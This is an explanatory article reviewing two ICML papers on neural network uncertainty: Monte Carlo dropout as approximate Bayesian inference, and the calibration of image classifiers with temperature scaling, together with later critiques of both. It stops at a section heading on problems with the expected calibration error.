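# Do Neural Networks Know What They Do Not Know? The ICML Papers of Gal and Ghahramani (2016) and Guo et al. (2017)

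## What it means for a neural network to know what it does not know

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning is the study of how well a model's outputs can indicate when its predictions are likely to be wrong. It matters most where mistakes are serious and someone or something else could take over. For example, a doctor can look at a scan again, and a car can rely on another sensor. Two papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) shaped how researchers approach the question for neural networks. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a way to get uncertainty estimates from already trained networks with little extra work. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident and that adjusting their confidence with one fitted number corrected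 most of the problem. The two papers use "uncertainty" in slightly different senses, and treating these as the same has caused a fair amount of later confusion.

### From logits to confidence

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its adjustable constants are the weights, and training consists of changing them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. For each input it computes one raw score, or logit, per class. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

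softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, and K is the number of classes. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, and its confidence is that output, 0.84 in this example.

The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding ten to all of them does not change the probabilities. The exponential also amplifies those gaps. Tripling logits of 4, 2 and 1 to 12, 6 and 3 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.997.

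One reason to read these outputs as probabilities is that the usual training loss for classifiers, the negative log-likelihood, is smallest on average when the outputs equal the true probabilities of the classes. That average covers only the kind of data that the training set represents, so the loss does not constrain the outputs where there are no data.

### High confidence far from the data

Gal and Ghahramani begin with a sketch of this problem. It shows an idealised two-class task in which all the training data lie in a band in the middle of the horizontal axis. A curve shows the fitted function that feeds the softmax, both inside the band and beyond it. At x\*, a point far outside the band, the curve is so far from zero that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1, and this confidence comes entirely from extrapolating the curve.

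Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of the claim for a very common type of real network. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest keeps growing, and the largest softmax output tends to 1. If the gap between two classes grows from zero by one per unit of distance, the confidence reaches 0.99995 after ten units.

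The theorem covers almost every direction. It requires that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region, which is true of practically any normally trained network. But it also requires that inputs can move arbitrarily far, and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues grant that the result doesn't apply directly to images. They also show that some classifiers avoid the fault. In a radial basis function network, the logits depend on the distance to stored training points, and far from all of those points the softmax outputs are each about 1/K.

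### Three meanings of the phrase

Researchers judge whether a network knows what it does not know by checking a score that comes with each answer, because they cannot check directly what the network "knows". They may want this score to have one or more of three properties. The first is calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy on average, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The second is ranking, which means that likely errors get lower scores than likely successes. The third is that the score shows more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

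A perfectly calibrated model can still fail to rank its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, give the standard example of a model whose confidence always equals the base rate. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a hospital that wanted to send the hundred riskiest cases to a doctor would have to pick them at random, and would catch about ten of the hundred errors.

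A network can also rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98, a cut-off at 0.985 separates them perfectly, although the answers with 98% confidence are never right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements. They argue that deferral, which hands doubtful cases to a person or another system, needs only ranking. A user can find the cut-off that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted answers in a labelled validation set, then apply it to new cases, without interpreting the scores as probabilities.

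Mbacke and colleagues prefer calibrated probabilities because a decision-maker can weigh them against the harm each error would cause. If missing a tumour is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary second look, then a second look is worthwhile whenever the confidence that there is no tumour is below 0.98, and a ranking alone can't provide that confidence. Both positions seem right to me for their intended uses.

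 Ranking is enough for choosing which cases to hand over, and calibration is necessary for working out whether a handover is worth its price.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, though papers on the first task often give the second as their purpose. Inputs can be unfamiliar because of distribution shift, which is a difference, small or large, between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears. It may well be right about an ape from a breed absent from the training set, though the picture is unfamiliar. It must get a meerkat wrong, since "meerkat" is not among its answers. It will also misclassify some ordinary bears. When Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from the separate research fields against one another, under many kinds of shift, the plain softmax confidence did best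 overall. That should temper the lesson of the previous section, because a score that fails badly in the limit can still be hard to beat on the inputs that people actually test.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers also classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with an example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both on whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and on whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary settles the meaning of the word, but nothing settles the result of the toss in advance. The difference matters in practice when a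 system can put off a decision or collect more examples.

To put numbers on this, Bayesian statistics replaces the single set of weights that training normally produces with a probability distribution over all possible sets. The posterior, p(ω | X, Y), is that distribution once the training inputs X and outputs Y are in: it gives high probability to weights ω that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. A prediction for a new input x\* is then an average over the posterior:

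p(y\* | x\*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y\* | x\*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

This changes the prediction at the distant point in Gal and Ghahramani's sketch. Many curves fit the band of training data about equally well but diverge outside it. If half of them give class 1 a probability near 1 and the other half a probability near 0, the average is about 0.5, which reflects the uncertainty much better than the 1 from a single curve. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates it.

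Researchers also often use the posterior to split total uncertainty into two parts. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is how spread out a distribution is. For two classes, it runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (even odds). The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Researchers call the average entropy of the individual predictions aleatoric uncertainty, and they call the remainder, which measures disagreement among the weights, epistemic uncertainty. Take two equally probable sets of weights. If both give even odds, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives class 1 a probability of 1 and the other gives it a probability of 0, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

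Not everyone accepts that reading. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same case of two opposed models to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Researchers who define it as disagreement call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible call it close to minimal, because only two are left. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that with finite data the two terms only estimate what unlimited data would leave or remove, and these estimates can be far off. In experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, estimates of the two kinds rose and fell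 almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are useful for a rough distinction, but claims that a method has measured one kind separately from the other deserve more suspicion.

### Dropout as a training method

Dropout is a remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidental patterns in its training examples that don't carry over to new ones, and it has no obvious connection to uncertainty. During training, it randomly sets some units to zero in the layers where it applies, with a new random choice for each example. The network has to produce its answer from the remaining units, so no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. At prediction time, practitioners usually switch dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate, which gives one fixed answer per input, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving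 it on.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration has an exact definition. Write Ŷ for the classifier's answer, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can verify perfect calibration, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore group answers into bins of similar confidence, and a reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. Perfect calibration puts every bar on the diagonal, and bars below it mean overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

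The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With n answers in M bins, where bin Bₘ holds |Bₘ| of them,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 48 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The other 40 have confidence 0.65, and 26 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

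The absolute value in the formula keeps overconfidence in one bin from canceling underconfidence in another. If 35 of the forty less confident answers had been right, overall accuracy would have equaled the average confidence of 0.83, but the ECE would have been 0.18. In the original example, replacing 0.95 with 0.80 reduces the ECE to zero. This doesn't correct any answers, and the twelve wrong answers in the larger group still have the same confidence as the 48 correct ones.

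Early measurements of this kind suggested that neural networks were well calibrated. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class tasks, training every model on 4,000 cases. Boosted trees and support vector machines gave distorted probabilities. The neural networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely, and correcting their probabilities afterwards seemed to help slightly on only one task. These were small networks, and the diagrams show the best-calibrated of many variants for each task, so the result shows how well calibrated such networks could be. Still, this was the accepted view at ICML in 2005, and Guo and colleagues overturned it twelve years later.

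### The two papers

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, both at the University of Cambridge, presented their paper at ICML in New York in June 2016. It mainly addresses uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Its opening sketch and its objection that people mistake softmax outputs for model confidence both concern points far from the data. Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger, all at Cornell University, presented theirs at ICML in Sydney in August 2017. It addresses calibration and assumes that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so unfamiliar inputs are outside its scope.

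Both papers give deferral to a human as a reason why a network's uncertainty matters. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that a post office sorting letters by zip code could pass uncertain inputs to a person, and Guo and colleagues would hand a diagnosis to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. Deferral depends on how well the network ranks inputs by uncertainty, and neither paper reports a measure of ranking alone.

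## Gal and Ghahramani (2016): estimating uncertainty by leaving dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani argued that anyone who trains a network with dropout also unintentionally computes an approximate posterior over its weights. Sampling from this posterior requires no retraining and no change to the network. One runs the same input through the network several times with dropout still on and looks at how much the outputs differ. This is called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. The method is so easy to use that people would probably have tried it without any theory, so it helps to judge its usefulness separately from whether the Bayesian interpretation is correct.

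### From the dropout loss to a posterior

The argument starts from the loss that dropout training minimises. Let N be the number of training examples, yᵢ the target for example i, ŷᵢ the network's output with some units dropped, and E the error between them. Let Wⱼ and bⱼ be the weights and the added constants (biases) of layer j. Then

L = (1/N) Σᵢ E(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (‖Wⱼ‖² + ‖bⱼ‖²)

The last part is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets its strength.

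The argument next uses a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, much as a neural network stacks layers. Gal and Ghahramani choose a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random hidden units, then approximate that average with a finite number of units. This turns the deep Gaussian process into a neural network whose weights have a normal prior distribution with variance 1/l², where l is the length-scale. A small l allows functions that change quickly.

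Gal and Ghahramani approximate this model's posterior with variational inference, which means choosing a family of simple distributions q(ω) over the weights ω and finding the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q/p), where p is the posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose q to match dropout. They start with a fixed matrix Mⱼ for each layer and set each of its columns to zero with probability 1 − p, independently of the others. Each column carries one unit's output to the next layer, so zeroing a column drops that unit. A draw from q is therefore the same as a dropout pass, where p is the probability of keeping a unit.

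Making q close to the posterior amounts to minimising

−Σₙ ∫ q(ω) log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where p(ω) is the prior. The sum rewards fitting the data. Estimating each of its integrals from a single draw of q gives the error term of dropout training, with new random zeros for each example. The KL term keeps q near the prior, and for wide layers it comes out approximately as a penalty of p l²/2 on the squared entries of each Mⱼ, which is weight decay again. Dividing everything by τN, where the precision τ is one over the variance of the noise in the targets, recovers the dropout loss L for a suitable λ.

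The match between dropout and approximate Bayesian inference applies to networks with dropout before every weight layer. Image classifiers of the time usually had dropout only near the end, and Gal and Ghahramani note in their appendix that this mixes Bayesian layers with ordinary ones.

### The procedure

To predict at a new input, run T random passes and call their outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T. For a single numerical output,

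prediction = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − (prediction)²

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Suppose p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 450 and λ = 0.001, so that τ = 1. If four passes give 9, 10, 10 and 11, the prediction is their mean, 10. The variance of the passes is 0.5, and adding the noise term 1/τ = 1 gives a total variance of 1.5. The noise term is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between inputs comes from the spread of the passes.

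In classification, one averages the softmax outputs instead and measures uncertainty from the passes, for example by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Gal and Ghahramani say the passes can run at the same time and so take no extra time, but this depends on the hardware. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2019), running time hardly changed up to five passes, the most the graphics processor could run in parallel, and then rose significantly.

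### The 2016 experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first tested extrapolation. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric CO₂ from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict values well beyond the last measurement. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropped units with probability 0.1 or 0.2. None of them continued the seasonal cycle. With dropout off, the network predicted a senseless value at a distant point, with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on, a network of ReLU units was just as wrong, but its uncertainty grew with distance from the data. With TanH units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, the uncertainty stayed bounded, and the plot needed a band of eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. The method's uncertainty estimates far from the data therefore depend heavily on the type of unit.

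For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained a small image network on handwritten digits and tested it on a 1 rotated in twelve stages, with 100 passes per image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For images near the middle of the sequence, the softmax outputs of individual passes were scattered over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a system could have asked a person for the label. The example is a good illustration, but it covers only one digit and doesn't measure how many errors such a rule would catch.

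In their broadest test, Gal and Ghahramani used ten regression datasets to compare dropout with an earlier form of variational inference and with probabilistic backpropagation, which also keeps a distribution over weights. They measured root mean squared error, the typical size of a prediction error, and log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that a model assigned to the true value. Higher log-likelihood is better, and overconfident errors and needlessly wide predictions both lower it. They reported that dropout did significantly better on every dataset but one.

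That claim is too strong for some of the datasets. On Boston house prices, dropout's error was 2.97 against 3.01 for probabilistic backpropagation, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.18, so the two are indistinguishable. Their log-likelihoods were −2.46 and −2.57, a gap of about one combined standard error. On two other datasets, all three methods had the same error to two decimals. Dropout's lead was clear elsewhere. Its error in predicting the strength of concrete was 5.23 against 5.67, with standard errors near 0.1. In October 2016, Gal and Ghahramani corrected dropout's standard errors, which they had overstated by a factor of 4.5 (the Boston figure had been 0.85). They also added results with ten times as much training, and dropout then had the lowest error on the drag of yachts, the one dataset where it had lost.

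In a control run on the Boston data without dropout, all passes agreed, so the predicted variance was the constant 1/τ. The log-likelihood was still −2.59, about the same as for probabilistic backpropagation. Most of the score on this dataset seems to come from accurate predictions and a sensible noise level, and only a little from the spread between passes, which is the new part of the method.

The last experiment was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A simulated agent moved around a small world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for green ones. The standard agent usually took the action that looked best and otherwise took a random one. The dropout agent made one random pass before each move and took the action that looked best in that pass, a strategy called Thompson sampling. Its average reward rose above 1 within 25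 batches of training, while the standard agent needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still sampling random moves, whereas the standard agent had stopped exploring by then. A real posterior would have narrowed as the agent gained experience, so the exploration would have faded without any adjustment.

### Does the spread behave like a posterior?

Ian Osband raised this objection at a workshop in 2016, using a network simple enough to solve by hand. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's formula for the best weights and extended his analysis. The network has K units and no input. Its output is f = Σₖ dₖwₖ, where dₖ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and training should make it predict the average ȳ of the observed values.

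With dropout, all the weights should settle at a common value w. The number of units kept then follows a binomial distribution, which gives f a mean of wKp and a variance of w²Kp(1 − p). The expected squared distance from ȳ is the variance plus the squared difference between the mean and ȳ. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = ȳ / (Kp − p + 1), and therefore

variance = K p (1 − p) ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)²

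This formula includes neither the number of observations nor their noise. With K = 500, p = 0.8 and ȳ = 10, the variance is 0.050 whether the network has seen ten observations or ten million.

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior variance of an unknown average under a vague prior is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. Verdoja and Kyrki used 3,200 observations with a standard deviation of either 1 or 10, so the right answers would be about 0.0003 and 0.03, a hundredfold difference. The trained networks gave 0.058 and 0.076, which barely reflect that difference. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the departures from 0.050 to sampling noise, but a million passes should leave little of it. Slightly unequal trained weights would also raise the variance, and seem a likelier cause.

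In the formula, the variance also grows with ȳ², so doubling the value to be predicted quadruples the variance, even if the data determine both values equally well. In a small non-linear network, Verdoja and Kyrki again found that the spread varied with the dropout rate and the size of the output. When they gave the last layer a bias and trained the network on noisy data with a constant average, the weights went to zero and the bias to the average, so the estimated uncertainty was zero.

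Gal and Ghahramani found, however, that TanH networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty on the CO₂ data. Under the one-layer formula, the variance would be more than twice as large at 0.2. Their networks were much deeper and had weight decay, which may explain the difference. The one-layer case proves that dropout need not behave like a posterior, but it doesn't show how far dropout in a given large network departs from one.

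Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, tested dropout on a problem where the exact posterior is known. Their regression model had ten weights, so dropout could produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of it. None of these was the true model, which therefore got a probability of zero. Any finite collection of networks would almost certainly fail the same test, so the placement of the 1,024 versions is a more serious problem. Training fixes a single set of weights, and all the other versions come from setting some of those weights to zero. As a result, the approximation has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, and the positions of the peaks don't reflect what the data leave uncertain. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different model, with an on/off switch attached to each weight. Training fits the weights to the data but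 leaves the switches' probabilities unchanged. All the spread comes from these switches, which would also explain the one-layer result.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) showed in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, also an ICML paper, that the KL divergence in the 2016 derivation is undefined. Dropout's q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and a normal prior gives any such set a probability of zero, so the ratio inside the logarithm has no meaning. The 2016 derivation avoids this by replacing each point with an extremely narrow normal distribution, but the divergence then goes to infinity as the width shrinks. Hron and colleagues made this remedy rigorous by subtracting a growing constant that does not depend on the weights and proving that the remainder has a well-defined limit. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence, and its gradients are identical to those of the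 2016 objective.

So the training procedure is unchanged, but a different quantity justifies it. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising that quantity gives a sensible approximation to the posterior. Researchers can normally tune a model's prior settings with the same objective as its weights, but this quantity lacks the property that lets them do so. That might explain why dropout users have had to find those settings by trying many values on held-out data.

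### A gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether MC dropout becomes less certain where it has no training data. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, left a gap in the middle, and compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled from the posterior, using a method that needs much more computation. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both grew less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but MC dropout's variance stayed nearly constant throughout. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points around an empty circle, MC dropout's variance was no higher inside the circle than outside, although its errors inside were large.

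Uncertainty did grow in the CO₂ experiment, and the difference in set-ups may explain why. Djupskås and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 units (124 in two dimensions) and dropped hidden units with probability 0.15. Gal and Ghahramani used four or five layers of 1,024 units and reported that they couldn't fit the CO₂ data with fewer layers. Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed "before the method can be fully rejected".

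But size may not be the whole explanation. The outputs of ReLU units tend to grow as an input moves away from the centre of the data, and dropping a unit with a large output changes the result more. The spread would then grow with distance from the centre, whether or not there are data nearby, and a gap near the middle would not by itself increase it. Gal and Ghahramani warn in the appendix that the model's uncertainty can increase with the magnitude of the data. Larger networks can also do worse. In experiments on standard image datasets, *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in networks with very many parameters, sometimes even with little training data, although theory predicts the opposite.

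### Repairs, and the practical defence

The most direct repair is to learn the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem, because a network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but those weights must also fit the data. They include the rate r = 1 − p in the variational objective. The entropy of the on/off choice pushes r towards 0.5, while the data-fitting term pushes it towards zero, more strongly as the amount of data grows.

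Training by gradients needs an objective that changes smoothly with r, which a strict on/off choice does not allow. Gal and colleagues replace it with

z = sigmoid((log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)) / t)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is nearly always close to 1 (drop the unit) or close to 0 (keep it), but it varies smoothly with r.

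In the one-layer formula, lowering r from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts the variance from 0.050 to 0.004, so a learned rate can add the missing dependence on the amount of data. In a test with a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 as the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell with them. On nine real regression datasets, the better of two versions had a higher log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five. Each layer has a single learned rate for all inputs, which can set the general level of uncertainty but doesn't directly increase it where data are missing.

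Combining several trained networks addresses this problem better. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty widened in the gap, because the networks agreed near the data and diverged elsewhere. The shape of the uncertainty came even closer to the Bayesian one when they trained the networks without dropout, so MC dropout contributed little to the improvement. An earlier comparison had also counted against the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband and three co-authors reported that dropout samples stayed tightly clustered around one fitted curve, while networks trained on different resamples of the data gave more satisfying intervals. Their explanation was that dropout "only perturbs locally from a single neural network fit".

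Several networks need several times as much computation, though, which is one practical argument for MC dropout. Deferral also requires only a good ranking of cases, which does not take an exact posterior. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani state that the dropout model "is not calibrated" and recommend comparing each uncertainty with those on the training data. A standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but low if most lie between 10 and 15. Speed can matter as well. In the 2019 planning study, networks trained on resampled data took orders of magnitude longer to run than dropout, with little difference in the study's outcome score, and its authors judged dropout more realistic for a system that has to respond as it operates.

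This defence is sound, but it means that the value of MC dropout has to be tested in each application. If the spread grows with the size of the prediction, ranking cases by spread will send the largest predictions to the expert, whether or not they are the most likely to be wrong. If the spread stays the same across a gap in the training data, cases in the gap will not stand out. A labelled test set that includes such cases would reveal both faults, and the 2016 derivation does not remove the need for that test.

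## Guo et al. (2017): measuring and correcting overconfidence

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older networks but less well calibrated. The clearest case is CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, got 45% of the test images wrong and had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a type of network with shortcut connections between its layers, got only 28% wrong, but its ECE was 16.53%.

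On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the gap between the networks was much smaller, with an ECE of 4.6% for the ResNet and 3.02% for LeNet. These numbers are a little misleading because a classifier that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate. Such a classifier's ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and confidence can't exceed 1. The ResNet's error rate was 6.21%, so its ECE was about three quarters of the maximum, compared with about a fifth for LeNet.

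The CIFAR-100 ResNet also had the highest ECE of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues measured. Most had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two networks tested scored 5.48% and 6.28%.

### Suspected causes

Guo and colleagues looked for causes by varying one property of a network at a time on CIFAR-100. Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its errors but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Adding weight decay kept lowering the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet well past the point of best accuracy. Designers had been making networks deeper and wider, adding batch normalisation and reducing weight decay, all of which worsened calibration in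 these tests. The best ImageNet networks of 2015, for example, used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones.

The proposed explanation for overconfidence involves the log loss (the negative log-likelihood), which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Raising a right answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss by about 0.1. On a new image that the network gets wrong, the same increase in confidence might cut the true class's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the loss by 2.3. The training set has almost no misclassified images left to limit the network's confidence, but the test set has many.

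Guo and colleagues show that a 110-layer ResNet overfit its probabilities but not its answers during training. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) tenfold, and both the test error and the test log loss dropped immediately. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

This explains how one network can become overconfident, but not why some designs are more overconfident than others. Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality". *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points to theoretical work on simpler models in which calibration doesn't steadily worsen as parameters are added, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

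### Temperature scaling

The correction that Guo and colleagues recommend divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

new confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.94 at T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. At T = 2 the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top class gets 0.74. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Confidence approaches 1/K as T grows and 1 as T approaches zero.

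The network's weights stay fixed while one chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. At that T, the following two sums are equal:

Σᵢ zᵢ(yᵢ) = Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢ(k) qᵢ(k)

The left side contains the logits of the true classes, and the right side contains the logits expected if the true classes followed the scaled probabilities q. An overconfident network gives too much probability to its highest logits, which makes the right side too large, and raising T lowers it. The log loss has a single minimum in 1/T, so a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

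Temperature scaling fits T using the same loss that produced the overconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro give the usual explanation for why this works, that a single number fitted to fresh data has little room to overfit. They also point out that if the network makes no errors on the held-out set, more confidence always lowers the loss, so the best T is zero. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and the "correction" then makes overconfidence worse. Requiring T to be at least 1 avoids this problem, but it also prevents correcting an underconfident network.

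With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which cases look most doubtful. If d is the gap between the two logits, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

and this rises with d at every T. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) accordingly describes two-class temperature scaling as a strictly increasing map. A hospital that sends its hundred least confident cases to a doctor would send the same hundred before and after. What changes is the effect of a fixed cut-off such as 0.8, because more or fewer cases fall below it.

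With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. For example, one case might have logits 4, 1 and 0, and another 4, 1.4 and −6. At T = 1 the first case has the higher confidence, 0.936 against 0.931. At T = 2 it has the lower, 0.736 against 0.782, because raising the temperature gives more weight to its third class. Any improvement in the ranking is a by-product, since T is fitted to minimize log loss.

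### Rival methods

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several more flexible corrections. Histogram binning groups held-out predictions by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers in its group. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. The table gives the ECE for four of the image classifiers. Cars is a set of photographs of 196 kinds of car.

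| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 2.66% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.58% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4.30% | 1.74% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 4.36% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |

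Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks", but it had the lowest ECE in only ten of their fifteen image experiments. Histogram binning did better on Cars, a CIFAR-10 ResNet and a dataset of house numbers, and vector scaling did slightly better on two CIFAR-100 networks. Temperature scaling did not have the lowest ECE on any of the four text datasets.

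The practical recommendation to use temperature scaling still holds, because histogram binning has a drawback that the ECE does not measure. With many classes, binning treats each class separately and can change the network's answer. It raised the error rate from 14.3% to 16.2% on Cars and from 22.6% to 48.3% on one ImageNet network. Temperature scaling also had the lower log loss in all three image experiments where histogram binning had the lower ECE.

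Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters. With 100 classes it has 10,100, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit them. It raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's error rate from 28% to 39%. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it was close to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that one number captures most of it.

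Later work has reported better results with matrix scaling. Mattei and Loureiro report that it can compete with temperature scaling if one penalises large parameters carefully, although they prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes an answer. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, found that ordinary matrix scaling again failed to converge on CIFAR-100, but trained stably when they learned it together with the network, at a slower rate. Slowing the learning of the network's last layer worked about as well and needed no extra parameters or held-out data.

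### Problems with the ECE

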